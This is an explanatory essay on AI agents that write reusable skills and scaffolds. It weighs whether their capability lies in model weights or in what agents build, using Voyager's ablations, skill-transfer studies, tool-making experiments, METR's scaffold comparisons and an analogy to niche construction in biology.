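# AI agents that write their own skills and scaffolds: does capability live in the weights or in what agents build?

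## What agents build, and what biologists mean by niche construction

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Some agents save code, instructions and notes, which they or other agents reuse in new tasks. A few also edit the program that runs them. As the saved material grows, it gets harder to say whether an agent's ability belongs to the trained model, to what agents have built around it, or to a combination of the two that makes no sense to split.

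Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, is the usual example. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with stored skills, describes how it works. One component proposes a task, such as making a pickaxe. The model writes a JavaScript function for the task, and the game runs it. If the function works, Voyager saves it with a plain-language description. On a later task, Voyager retrieves the functions whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the new request, and the model can call one of them instead of working out the steps again. Each saved function gives the model another one to use without changing the model itself.

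### Weights, scaffolds, tools and skills

The model consists of *weights*, numbers set by training that determine how it responds to any input. In most systems that write their own skills, the weights stay fixed while the agent works, and the *context window* changes from moment to moment. This window is the text the model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the user's request and the output of the commands so far. Its size is limited, and its contents are lost when the session ends. Jiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that has fixed the same sort of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

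The *scaffold*, which many writers call a harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. It assembles the text for the context window, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A *tool* is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as searching the web or writing a file. A *skill* is a stored procedure that an agent can reuse, either executable code or written instructions with optional scripts. The agent retrieves skills from a *skill library*.

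| Part | After the task ends | Can another model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Remain, normally unchanged | No, another model has its own |
| Context window | Lost, unless something saves the text | Only as copied text |
| Scaffold | Remains | Yes, if someone connects the other model to it |
| Tool | Remains | Yes, if the other model's scaffold offers it |
| Skill | Remains in the library | Yes, as a file |

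The last column concerns only copying. A second model can open the same file, but only an experiment can show whether doing so improves that model's performance. Here, an agent's *constructed environment* means everything outside the weights that agents have written and that persists for later use (skills, tools, notes, scaffold code).

Jiang and colleagues also define a skill formally, as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, which takes the agent's observations and goal and returns yes or no. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to a call on another skill, so skills can nest. T determines when the skill has finished. R is the interface, which consists of the skill's name, parameters and return values. Without C, there is no test for when to use the skill, and without T, the calling program has no signal to resume. Without R, no program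 can call the procedure, and without π, there is only a label. A plan does not meet this definition because it serves one session and cannot run as it stands. A record of past events does not meet it either, because it preserves what happened rather than how to act.

### Functions and folders

Stored skills commonly take one of two forms. One is the executable function, which Voyager uses. Given the same inputs, a function produces the same outputs, so engineers can test it like any other software. But a change in the interface it relies on can break it.

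The other common form is a folder of instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the best-known version, which the company built for its Claude models. The folder must contain a file called SKILL.md, which has a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The format's website, Agent Skills, describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md into its context window. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed. An agent can therefore have many skills available while its context window holds little more than a list of them.

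Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Claude could already read PDFs fairly well but had trouble filling in forms. The skill's main file points to a second file, forms.md, which Claude opens only when it has a form to fill in. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts every form field from a PDF. Claude can run the script without loading it or the PDF into the context window.

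Code like that script does the same work whichever model calls it, whereas a written instruction has no effect until a model acts on it, and two models may act on it differently. If capability can sit outside the weights at all, the case therefore looks easier to make for stored code, though a model still has to pick the right function at the right time. Many SKILL.md folders contain both code and instructions, and Jiang and colleagues warn that when the two conflict, the agent has to decide which to follow.

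Anthropic launched the format on October 16, 2025 and published it as an open standard on December 18. By December 20, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent (Willison, 2025), so the same folder can be used in rival companies' products. People wrote most of the first skills, but Anthropic already advised users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. A skill that a model writes is called a *self-generated skill*, and one that people write or select is called a *curated skill*.

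### Adding to the library, or rewriting the scaffold

An agent can change itself at different levels. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture (the scaffold, the order of work and the division of labour among several agents) and model parameters (the weights).

When an agent adds a skill to its library, it changes its assets, and the new skill has no effect until something retrieves it. Rewriting its scaffold changes the order and rules of its work, which may affect every later task, including tasks unrelated to the one that prompted the edit. Zhou and colleagues give the example of moving a validation step ahead of a resource-intensive rewrite. This adds no new operation, but the agent now writes the code under different assumptions. A small edit like this can matter more than a long new function,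 and its effect is harder to trace because no single call marks the point where it made a difference.

Most research goes into these two kinds of change rather than into changing the weights. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, 51 mainly update assets, 43 architecture and 14 the weights. These counts measure research effort, not which kind of change works.

The category excludes work from which an agent keeps nothing for next time. A coding agent that repairs a faulty program and saves nothing has changed the program but not itself. Zhou and colleagues also exclude saved records from an agent's evolution unless later work uses them, and they ask for a comparison with the earlier agent under similar conditions before anyone claims improvement.

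### Niche construction

Animals also change their surroundings and pass the changes on to their descendants. Biologists call this *niche construction* and often use earthworms as an example. According to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, a page on the website of the theory's proponents, earthworms have lived on land for millions of years but still have the physiology of their freshwater ancestors. They produce a lot of dilute urine, which should dry them out on land. They survive because they work the soil in ways that help them draw water into their bodies, so much of the fit between worm and soil comes from the worms' own changes to the soil.

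The argument behind the term goes back to the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) criticize the view that the environment sets a problem and natural selection shapes the organism to solve it. Their conceptual objection is that a niche cannot exist before the organism that fills it, because the organism's own activity defines the niche. Ecologists describe a bird's niche, for example, by listing what the bird eats, where it nests and how it forages. There are also endless possible ways of life that no animal follows, such as crawling on its stomach, laying eggs and eating grass. Their factual objection is that organisms keep changing the conditions they live under. Beavers make ponds, and white pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them and hardwoods take over.

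Lewontin put the contrast into two pairs of equations, which *What’s new about niche construction theory?*, from the same proponents' website, reproduces. Let O stand for the organism and E for its environment. The conventional account is

dO/dt = f(O, E), dE/dt = g(E).

The organism changes in a way that depends on itself and on its environment, while the environment changes by laws of its own. Lewontin's alternative alters one term:

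dO/dt = f(O, E), dE/dt = g(O, E).

Now the organism and the environment each depend on the other. The equations are a sketch and can mislead. Conventional biologists know that organisms change their surroundings, and Lewontin did not mean to deny that. He objected to treating the environment as something that could be described without mentioning the organism.

John Odling-Smee, a biologist at Oxford, coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. He was also the first to argue that it is an evolutionary process in its own right, according to *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016). A niche here means all the selection pressures on a population, and organisms construct one by changing those pressures. Laland (2006) stresses that the defining feature is the changed relation between organism and niche, so an animal that only moves to a new habitat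 is also constructing its niche.

Odling-Smee also contributed the idea of *ecological inheritance*, the altered environment, with its altered selection pressures, that earlier organisms leave to later ones. *Niche Construction*, a 1996 article by Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, gives web spiders as a case that falls short of this. The constant presence of webs over generations may have favoured new behaviour, such as building dummy spiders that distract birds. But spiders inherit the genes for spinning, not their parents' webs, so there is feedback without ecological inheritance. Cuckoos do leave an ecological inheritance, because the parent picks the nest in which the chick will hatch. Earthworms' changes to the soil build up over many generations, and the article argues that this should produce a time lag. Selection on a trait that depends on the soil may continue in the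 old direction for some generations after the pressure on the soil-working behaviour has eased or reversed. A beaver dam can also outlast the animals that built it, and while it stands it affects selection on beaver traits unrelated to building.

Since every organism changes its surroundings somehow, biologists need a way to tell which changes count. Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Under niche construction*, proposed criteria for this, which Laland and colleagues simplify to three:

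1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences selection pressures on some recipient organism, which may be the builder or another species.
3. At least one recipient population evolves in response.

The first two criteria define niche construction, and the third tests whether evolution has followed from it. Dairy farming meets all three because it changed what people could eat and favoured adults who could digest milk, and the gene variants for doing so spread. But Laland and colleagues concede that many nests and burrows have not yet been shown to meet the third, since nobody has demonstrated that building them affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. The word "significantly" also leaves a good deal to the researcher's judgement.

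Biologists agree that organisms engage in niche construction, but they disagree about whether it should count as a cause of evolution alongside natural selection. Some prefer Richard Dawkins's narrower idea of the *extended phenotype*, the effects that genes have outside the body, such as a beaver's dam.

### Three views of where capability lies

When an agent with a large skill library completes a task, the library may have supplied something the model lacked. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a skill may recommend an action the agent would have taken anyway, and then the library has added nothing except perhaps speed. There are three views of where the capability lies. On the *environment view*, the constructed environment holds a growing share of it. On the *weights view*, the constructed environment only stores or draws out what the weights can already do. On the *pairing view*,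 capability belongs to a model together with a particular environment, and no one can divide it between them.

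## The view that capability accumulates in what agents build

On the environment view, an agent with a large skill library can do things that the same model with an empty one cannot, and the gap widens as the library grows. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make a broad argument for a similar view in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, is the classic test because its developers both removed its library and gave the library to another agent.

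### Externalization

Zhou, Chai and colleagues define externalization as moving work that a model would otherwise do internally into lasting files and programs that people can inspect and later runs can reuse. They compare it with how writing, printing and computers helped people. Writing put knowledge into records that outlast memory, printing made those records cheap to copy, and computers took over arithmetic. Each took over part of the work, which left people more room to plan and invent without needing better brains.

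The idea behind the comparison comes from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied everyday aids to thinking. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of reading it on paper. A map similarly spares a traveller from having to keep the layout of the land in mind. In both cases people perform better although their own abilities have not changed.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues identify three places where models need outside help. A model starts each session with an empty context window, so a memory store keeps records of earlier work and supplies the relevant ones. It works out a long procedure afresh every time and may skip a step or stop early, so a skill gives it the procedure to follow. It also has to guess what request format an outside service accepts, so a *protocol* sets a fixed format that programs on both sides can read. Their example is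 a coding agent that must add a feature to a large repository, run the tests and submit the change for review. Without outside help, the model must keep the repository's layout, the project's conventions and the state of its own work in one prompt. Memory, skills and protocols make the task easier without changing the model's weights.

Files have practical advantages over weights. Developers can correct a fact in a file, such as who currently heads a government, by changing a line, whereas correcting it in the weights requires retraining or editing the model and risks damaging something else. They can also read the file, undo a bad edit and give a copy to another agent.

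Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*. They sort methods for improving agents by whether developers adjust the model itself or the things it calls, and they place a skill library that grows out of a fixed model's own work in the second group. They describe this route as needing fewer resources than training and avoiding *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new tasks destroys old abilities. In work on information retrieval, it matched the accuracy of training the agent while using far fewer examples, though they warn that the studies behind such comparisons may differ in other ways. They also note that the fixed model's own abilities limit what these additions can achieve.

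The argument that capability builds up outside the model, rather than just being stored there, rests on feedback. Agents write skills from records of past runs, better skills lead to better runs, and better runs leave better records. Zhou, Chai and colleagues add that errors can build up in the same way, since a false record can lead to a faulty skill, and runs that use the skill then add more false records.

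Much of this could be true even if the environment view were false. Zhou, Chai and colleagues write that a skill gives the model a workflow to follow, so the model doesn't have to invent one, and that it mostly does not widen the range of actions open to the agent. They also describe their account of skills as aids to thought as primarily theoretical. A defender of the weights view could accept all of this and say that a skill only makes the model more reliable at something it could already do.

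The best reply, I think most defenders of the environment view would agree, is that over a long task reliability turns into ability.

Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It finishes the whole task about 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times). If stored procedures raise its success rate on each step to 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time, even though it could already perform every step without them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues similarly attribute many agent failures to skipped or misordered steps rather than to actions the model cannot perform.

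Their review also covers more than the environment view needs, because people wrote much of what it counts as external, including the protocols and permission rules, while a constructed environment contains only what agents have written. Work also moves from external code into the model. As models get better at producing well-formed output, developers can discard code that used to check it.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues propose measuring how much capability sits outside the weights by removing components one at a time, or by swapping the model while keeping everything around it fixed. Voyager's developers had already removed components in 2023, and had also moved its library to another scaffold, though not to another model.

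### How Voyager fills its library

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) chose Minecraft for *VOYAGER* because it sets no goal and generates new terrain for every world. Players advance through a "tech tree" from wooden tools to stone, iron and then diamond. The researchers used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, through an interface that gave no access to its weights. Anything that carried over from one task to the next therefore had to be in the agent's files or in the game.

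The agent works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt contains the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, the agent's situation in the game, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. Early prompts leave out most of the detail, and health, hunger and time of day appear only after fifteen completed tasks. The prompt rules out building and planting, because the agent cannot see the screen to check the result.
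2. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, drafts a general suggestion for how to do the task. The program combines this with feedback from the game and converts it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. It then fetches the five stored skills whose descriptions lie closest.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function. Its prompt includes the five skills, a set of basic functions that the researchers wrote and, after a failed attempt, the previous code and what went wrong. The instructions ask for code general enough for later functions to reuse.
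4. The game runs the function and returns messages and errors. One message reports that the agent needs two more planks before it can make sticks. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, the error led it to craft a wooden axe instead.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. It receives the task and the agent's state, and returns a verdict along with advice if the attempt failed. For a task to mine five iron ore, five pieces of raw iron in the inventory count as success, since that is what the ore yields.
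6. After a success, GPT-3.5 describes the function in no more than six sentences, and the program stores the function under the embedding of that description. After a failure, the agent returns to step 2 with the new feedback. If four attempts fail, it adds the task to the failed list and asks for another.

Retrieval worked well in a test on 309 samples. The closest match was the right skill 80.2% of the time, and the top five matches included it 96.5% of the time. The judging step was less dependable because it relies on a model's reading of the agent's state. It sometimes did not count spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

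### Functions that call other functions

Wang and colleagues' appendix includes a stored function, smeltFiveRawIron, that turns raw iron into ingots. If the inventory has no furnace, the function calls craftFurnace. It then finds an empty spot beside the agent, places the furnace there and smelts the iron with coal. The functions for placing and smelting come from the researchers' basic set, but craftFurnace does not, so the agent must have written it earlier and can now run that whole procedure with one line.

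In Voyager, a new function can build on the results of old ones, and later functions can call it and build on its results. This is what Wang and colleagues mean when they describe the agent's abilities as compounding, and it is the closest Voyager comes to the accumulation that the environment view predicts. Later learning does not overwrite the old functions, whereas further training might overwrite something in the weights.

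Faults can build up in the same way. Another printed function, craftWoodenPlanks, searches the inventory for a log and calls mineWoodLog if it finds none. But it doesn't search again after mining the log. It uses the empty result of the first search and so tries to craft an item with no name, which cannot work. The agent probably had a log when the function passed its check, so this branch never ran. Any later function that calls craftWoodenPlanks without a log in the inventory will hit the same error.

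The printed skills are also narrow. Despite instructions to write general code, the library contains separate functions for smelting five pieces of raw iron, catching five fish and mining ten blocks of a particular stone. GPT-4 can read such a function and write a variant for another quantity, but then it is using the stored code as an example rather than calling it.

### With the library and without it

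Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing methods adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written self-criticism, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. They ran each method three times for up to 160 iterations, where an iteration is one round of prompting the model for code. Voyager found 63 different items. The appendix lists 11, 22 and 25 items for AutoGPT's three runs, and no more than five for any run of ReAct or Reflexion.

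The preprint reports that Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT, and the journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reports 3.1 times as many. Neither number isolates the library's effect, because Voyager also had a curriculum and AutoGPT did not. The relevant comparison for the environment view is between Voyager and the same system without its library. The table gives the average number of iterations each system needed to reach each level of the tech tree, the spread across runs, and the number of runs that reached it.

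| System | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 94 ± 72 (3 of 3) | 135 ± 103 (3 of 3) | None (0 of 3) |
| Voyager without library | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) | None (0 of 3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

The paper's most quoted speed figure is that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, in 6 iterations rather than 92. Without the library, Voyager needed 7 iterations, which is still about 13 times faster. Almost all of that advantage therefore came from other parts of the system, as expected early in a run, when the library holds very little.

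Voyager's library seems to matter more later in a run. The agent reached iron tools in 21 iterations with the library and 29 without it, and only a run with the library reached diamond. Wang and colleagues also report that without the library, the agent's discovery of new items tended to level off in the later stages. The environment view predicts an advantage that appears once the library has filled up.

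But three runs per version is very few. The ranges for iron tools overlap, and the version with the library was slightly slower to reach stone. Only one of the six runs reached diamond, and it used the library. If the library made no difference, there was still a 50% chance that the one successful run would be a run with the library.

### Giving the library to AutoGPT

Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four tasks that Voyager had not met while building its library: making a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and filling a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 iterations per attempt. For both Voyager and AutoGPT, GPT-4 first broke the task into subgoals. The researchers also ran a *transfer test*, an experiment that gives one agent or model a library built by another, by running AutoGPT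 with Voyager's library.

| System | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Voyager without library | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Voyager | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

AutoGPT alone solved none of the four tasks. With a library it had not written, it solved three of them at least once, succeeding in 4 of 12 attempts. This is the paper's best evidence for the environment view. AutoGPT had neither Voyager's curriculum nor its judging step, so any improvement came from the library. Wang and colleagues conclude that other methods can use the library as a ready-made asset.

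The library also made Voyager itself faster. The average number of iterations fell from 36 to 19 for the diamond pickaxe, from 30 to 18 for the golden sword, from 27 to 21 for the lava bucket and from 26 to 18 for the compass.

Yet Voyager without any library succeeded in 11 of its 12 attempts, far more than AutoGPT did with the library. In this test, the scaffold helped more than the stored skills. The scaffold is also outside the weights, so the result still counts against the idea that everything important is in them. Some later agents rewrite their own scaffolds, but people wrote Voyager's, so the agent did not accumulate the capability its scaffold provided.

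The test also weakens the diamond result from the free-exploration runs, where no run without the library reached diamond tools in 160 iterations. When the system without the library was explicitly given the task of making a diamond pickaxe, it succeeded in two of three attempts within 50 iterations. So the library did not supply a missing ability, but it may still have been useful in helping the agent get further down the tech tree when it chose its own tasks.

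### What the other parts contributed

An *ablation* removes or replaces one component of a system to see how well the system works without it. Wang and colleagues ran several, measuring how many different items the agent discovered. When they replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, the count fell by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent could do them. A task list that the researchers wrote by hand also led to fewer discoveries than GPT-4's choices. Removing the judging step reduced the count by 73%, because the agent could no longer tell when to move on or try again.

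In another test, GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing code, while GPT-4 still chose tasks and judged results. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code. This counts against the environment view, because the scaffold stayed the same but most of the capability disappeared with the weaker model.

The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 does not settle whether capability lives in the weights or in the library, because the model that writes code both fills the library and uses it. GPT-3.5 may have done badly because it could not use good skills, or because it never wrote any. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give GPT-3.5 the library that GPT-4 built, and they report no such test. Transferring the library to AutoGPT does not separate them either, because AutoGPT also relied on GPT-4, at least to break tasks into subgoals.

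Even in the version without a library, GPT-4 could call functions the researchers had written for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. When the agent died, it respawned nearby with its inventory intact. The ablation therefore measures what agent-written skills add to a generous set of human-written ones. With fewer ready-made functions, a library might contribute more, or the agent might struggle to write anything worth storing.

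### Libraries that pass between models

Several papers from 2026 run the kind of experiment that Voyager lacked. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) comes closest to giving GPT-3.5 what GPT-4 had built. It used GPT-4o to build skill libraries for two benchmarks, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and WebArena (tasks on websites), then gave the libraries unchanged to six models, including GPT-4o itself.

With the library, no model's success rate fell, and every model needed fewer turns on average. The smaller models gained most. On ALFWorld, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rose by 80.8% to 98.5%, above the 96.3% of the GPT-4o agent that produced the library. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini gained between 3.1% and 7.3%. The environment view easily explains this, since a small model can use procedures that it would have had trouble working out itself. But the models used the library on the same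 benchmark it came from, so the result shows transfer between models and is much weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task.

*Skill Transfer* (2026) rewrites a skill for the model that will use it. A strong agent runs once on a set of training tasks with the original skill. A weak agent then attempts the same tasks repeatedly, each time with a revised version of the skill, while its weights stay fixed. *Skill Transfer* compares this to *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, except that the strong agent's know-how goes into a text that people can read. If the comparison holds, revising a file can produce some of the improvements that would otherwise require changing the weights.

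*WikiSkill* (2026) concludes that stronger models do not necessarily produce better skills, so a library may not simply be a strong model's ability in written form. On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 33.0% without skills, 67.5% with skills developed by the much smaller Qwen-3.5-4B, and 73.9% with skills from Qwen-3.6-27B. Some skills captured general procedures, but others captured workarounds for one model's habits and could lower another model's score, an effect known as *negative transfer*.

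The Gemini result partly supports the environment view, because the file made a very large difference while the weights stayed the same. But we can't tell from the score alone whether a small model recorded something useful from its own attempts that Gemini lacked, or whether its notes prompted Gemini to use mathematics it already knew.

*SkillCommit* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B with skills written by different models. Skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its average accuracy across four tasks by 26.28 percentage points, and skills written by GPT-5.4 raised it by 20.78. Both sets of skills helped on every task. The 5.5-point difference between them is small compared with the gain from either, which suggests that much of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the skills.

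The same design produced a more surprising result in robotics. The agents in *SEAR* (2026) save code and notes as they practise, although the weaker models rarely reuse them. On RoboLab, a set of simulated robot tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library and 42.4% with the one it had built itself. When the researchers gave it libraries built by other models, it reached 60.6% with one of them, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents in the physical world. The model was the same throughout, so the difference of 18 percentage points between its own library and the borrowed one came from the files' contents.

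## The view that capability stays in the weights

A defender of the weights view can accept every result about borrowed skill libraries. On this view, a library contains what the model that wrote it worked out using its weights and could work out again. Two other arguments support the view: newer models seem to need less of the help that older scaffolds gave, and weak models seldom write anything worth keeping.

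### A library as stored computation

Take an agent that spends 20,000 tokens deriving a procedure. (A token is a short piece of text, the usual unit of a model's work.) Testing, describing and saving the procedure costs another 10,000 tokens, and finding and calling it later costs 2,000. The first task requires the derivation either way. If the agent needs the procedure n times in all, it spends:

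- without storage, 20,000 × n
- with storage, 20,000 + 10,000 + 2,000 × (n − 1)

Each later use saves 18,000 tokens, so storing the skill saves tokens overall from the second use. Fifty uses take 128,000 tokens instead of a million. More generally, if deriving the skill takes d tokens, storing it takes s and calling it takes u, storage saves tokens overall once the number of uses n exceeds 1 + s/(d − u).

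Real libraries will often do worse, because an agent can't know in advance which procedures it will need again. If it saves twenty and only one proves useful, it has used 200,000 tokens on saving and must call that one twelve more times to make up for them. Saving also helps less as models improve. If a newer model derives the procedure in 4,000 tokens and the other token counts stay the same, saving it lowers the total only from the seventh use.

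In this calculation, the agent gets the same results with fewer tokens but gains no new ability. On the weights view, a library only saves tokens.

"Could work out again" is too loose unless a defender of the weights view also sets a budget, because with unlimited attempts even a program that typed random characters would eventually produce everything in the library. Storage changes what fits into a budget. A task that needs eight such procedures takes 160,000 tokens from scratch and 16,000 with a library, so an agent with a limit of 100,000 can finish only with the library. A defender can reply that the limit should be higher, but there is always some limit, and the context window also imposes one.

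Scaffolds can also improve a model's results without giving it more attempts. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a system in which models rewrite formal mathematical proofs, for instance to make them shorter. A scaffold that supplied relevant context and the state of the proof doubled the length score of DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small model, from 0.118 to 0.236. The model had 16 attempts per proof both with and without the scaffold. Larger models also improved.

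### A costly model writes tools for a cheap one

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the work between two models. GPT-4 saw three solved examples of a task and wrote a general Python function for it. It then used three more examples to write tests, which also showed how to turn a question into a call to the function. GPT-3.5 received the function and the tests, and answered 240 new questions by writing one call for each.

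At the time, a GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call. Suppose that making a tool costs as much as ten GPT-4 calls, or 150 GPT-3.5 calls. Answering n questions directly with GPT-4 then costs as much as 15n GPT-3.5 calls, while having GPT-4 make the tool and GPT-3.5 use it costs as much as 150 + n. The second approach is cheaper from the eleventh question, and over 240 questions it costs about a ninth as much. Cai and colleagues call their store of tools a "functional cache". The name fits the weights view, since a cache normally holds only what a program could compute again.

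The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and how often, in five attempts, it wrote a tool that passed its tests.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone | Tools GPT-3.5 wrote | Tools GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deducing the order of five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
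| Closing nested brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

GPT-3.5 schedules every meeting correctly when it uses a tool written by GPT-4. It never managed to write a working tool for that task itself, so the algorithm came from GPT-4's weights. GPT-3.5 contributed the ability to turn a question in English into a function call. That ability matters too, because ada, an older and much smaller model, scored 0% with the same tool.

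The answer is different for brackets, sorting and remainders. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid tool for these every time, so its weights already contained the procedure and lacked only a reliable way to carry it out, which the Python interpreter supplied. GPT-4 had the same trouble with remainders, scoring 0% alone and 100% with its own tool. The comparison slightly overstates the tool's benefit, since on remainders and scheduling the models working alone had to answer without first reasoning step by step. Even so, a model can know an algorithm without being able to execute it reliably.

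The weights view can still be reconciled with the scheduling result if the capability is credited to the weights of whichever model wrote the tool. But the view is then of little use for assessing the agent that uses the tool. What GPT-3.5 can do in a given system depends on its tools as well as its weights, even if all the ingenuity in the tools came from another model.

### Feedback from outside the weights

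Comparing a library to a cache also leaves out what agents learn by running things. For example, an agent might learn from an error message that a company's billing system rejects any invoice without a certain department code, and save a note. The agent couldn't have worked out the code by reasoning, since it was in neither the weights nor the prompt, so the note stores an observation rather than the result of a computation.

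An agent can often repeat the observation, but not always. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, describes a task that limits how many times an agent can query a function. In several runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries with a script that didn't print the answers, and the model could not recover them from its weights.

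Agents vary widely in how much they gain from feedback. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, error messages led the tool-making model to correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. But the tasks were logic puzzles and simple algorithms, which left little to discover about the world, and the models date from 2023.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. In this study, models wrote scaffolds for a weaker model to use on four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want. Each model could test its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers before the researchers ran it on the full set. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote a scaffold for itself, its average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 68.1%. Its weights were the same with and without the scaffold, and the known answers supplied information that the weights lacked.

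Some of that gain may have come from something other than the labels. All 57 scaffolds that builders wrote for GPT-5.4-mini forced its answers into the required format, which doesn't require knowing the answers. On one benchmark with two options per question, GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 41.2%, worse than guessing, so it may have been losing marks for something other than poor reasoning. A defender of the weights view would say the scaffold recovered ability that a poor prompt had hidden.

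### Newer models and older scaffolds

According to the argument from absorption, developers eventually train models to do what scaffolds used to do, so anything agents build is a temporary substitute for better weights. Tool use is a clear example. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, notes that developers now train models to write tool calls in a structured format. It also calls the model the biggest contributor to a coding agent's performance, but states this as background and does not measure it.

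METR did measure something close to it. It compares models by *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, such as 50%. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe adds an adviser before each action, then generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. Critics suspected that models could do more in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, than in METR's scaffolds.

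The specialized products did no better. METR resampled its results many times to see how easily chance could explain the differences. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

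This is good evidence that elaborate scaffolds add little to simple ones for these two models on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence for the weights view as a whole. Every version had a loop and tools, so METR did not test the weights alone. Claude Code and Codex are also meant mainly for people who check in as the agent works, but METR ran them without a user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, so the choice of scaffold may still matter.

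Qian and colleagues had five builders write scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. GPT-5.4-mini gained 26.2 percentage points on average and Gemini only 11.0, which also seems to favour absorption. But Gemini had fewer errors left to correct, and the scaffolds removed about half of each model's errors (51% and 46%). The individual benchmarks are more informative than these averages. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from one on which it had scored 49% without a scaffold. On the two where it was already strongest, the scaffolds lowered its accuracy, from 82% to 77% and from 98% to 96%, so a scaffold may only interfere with what a model already does well.

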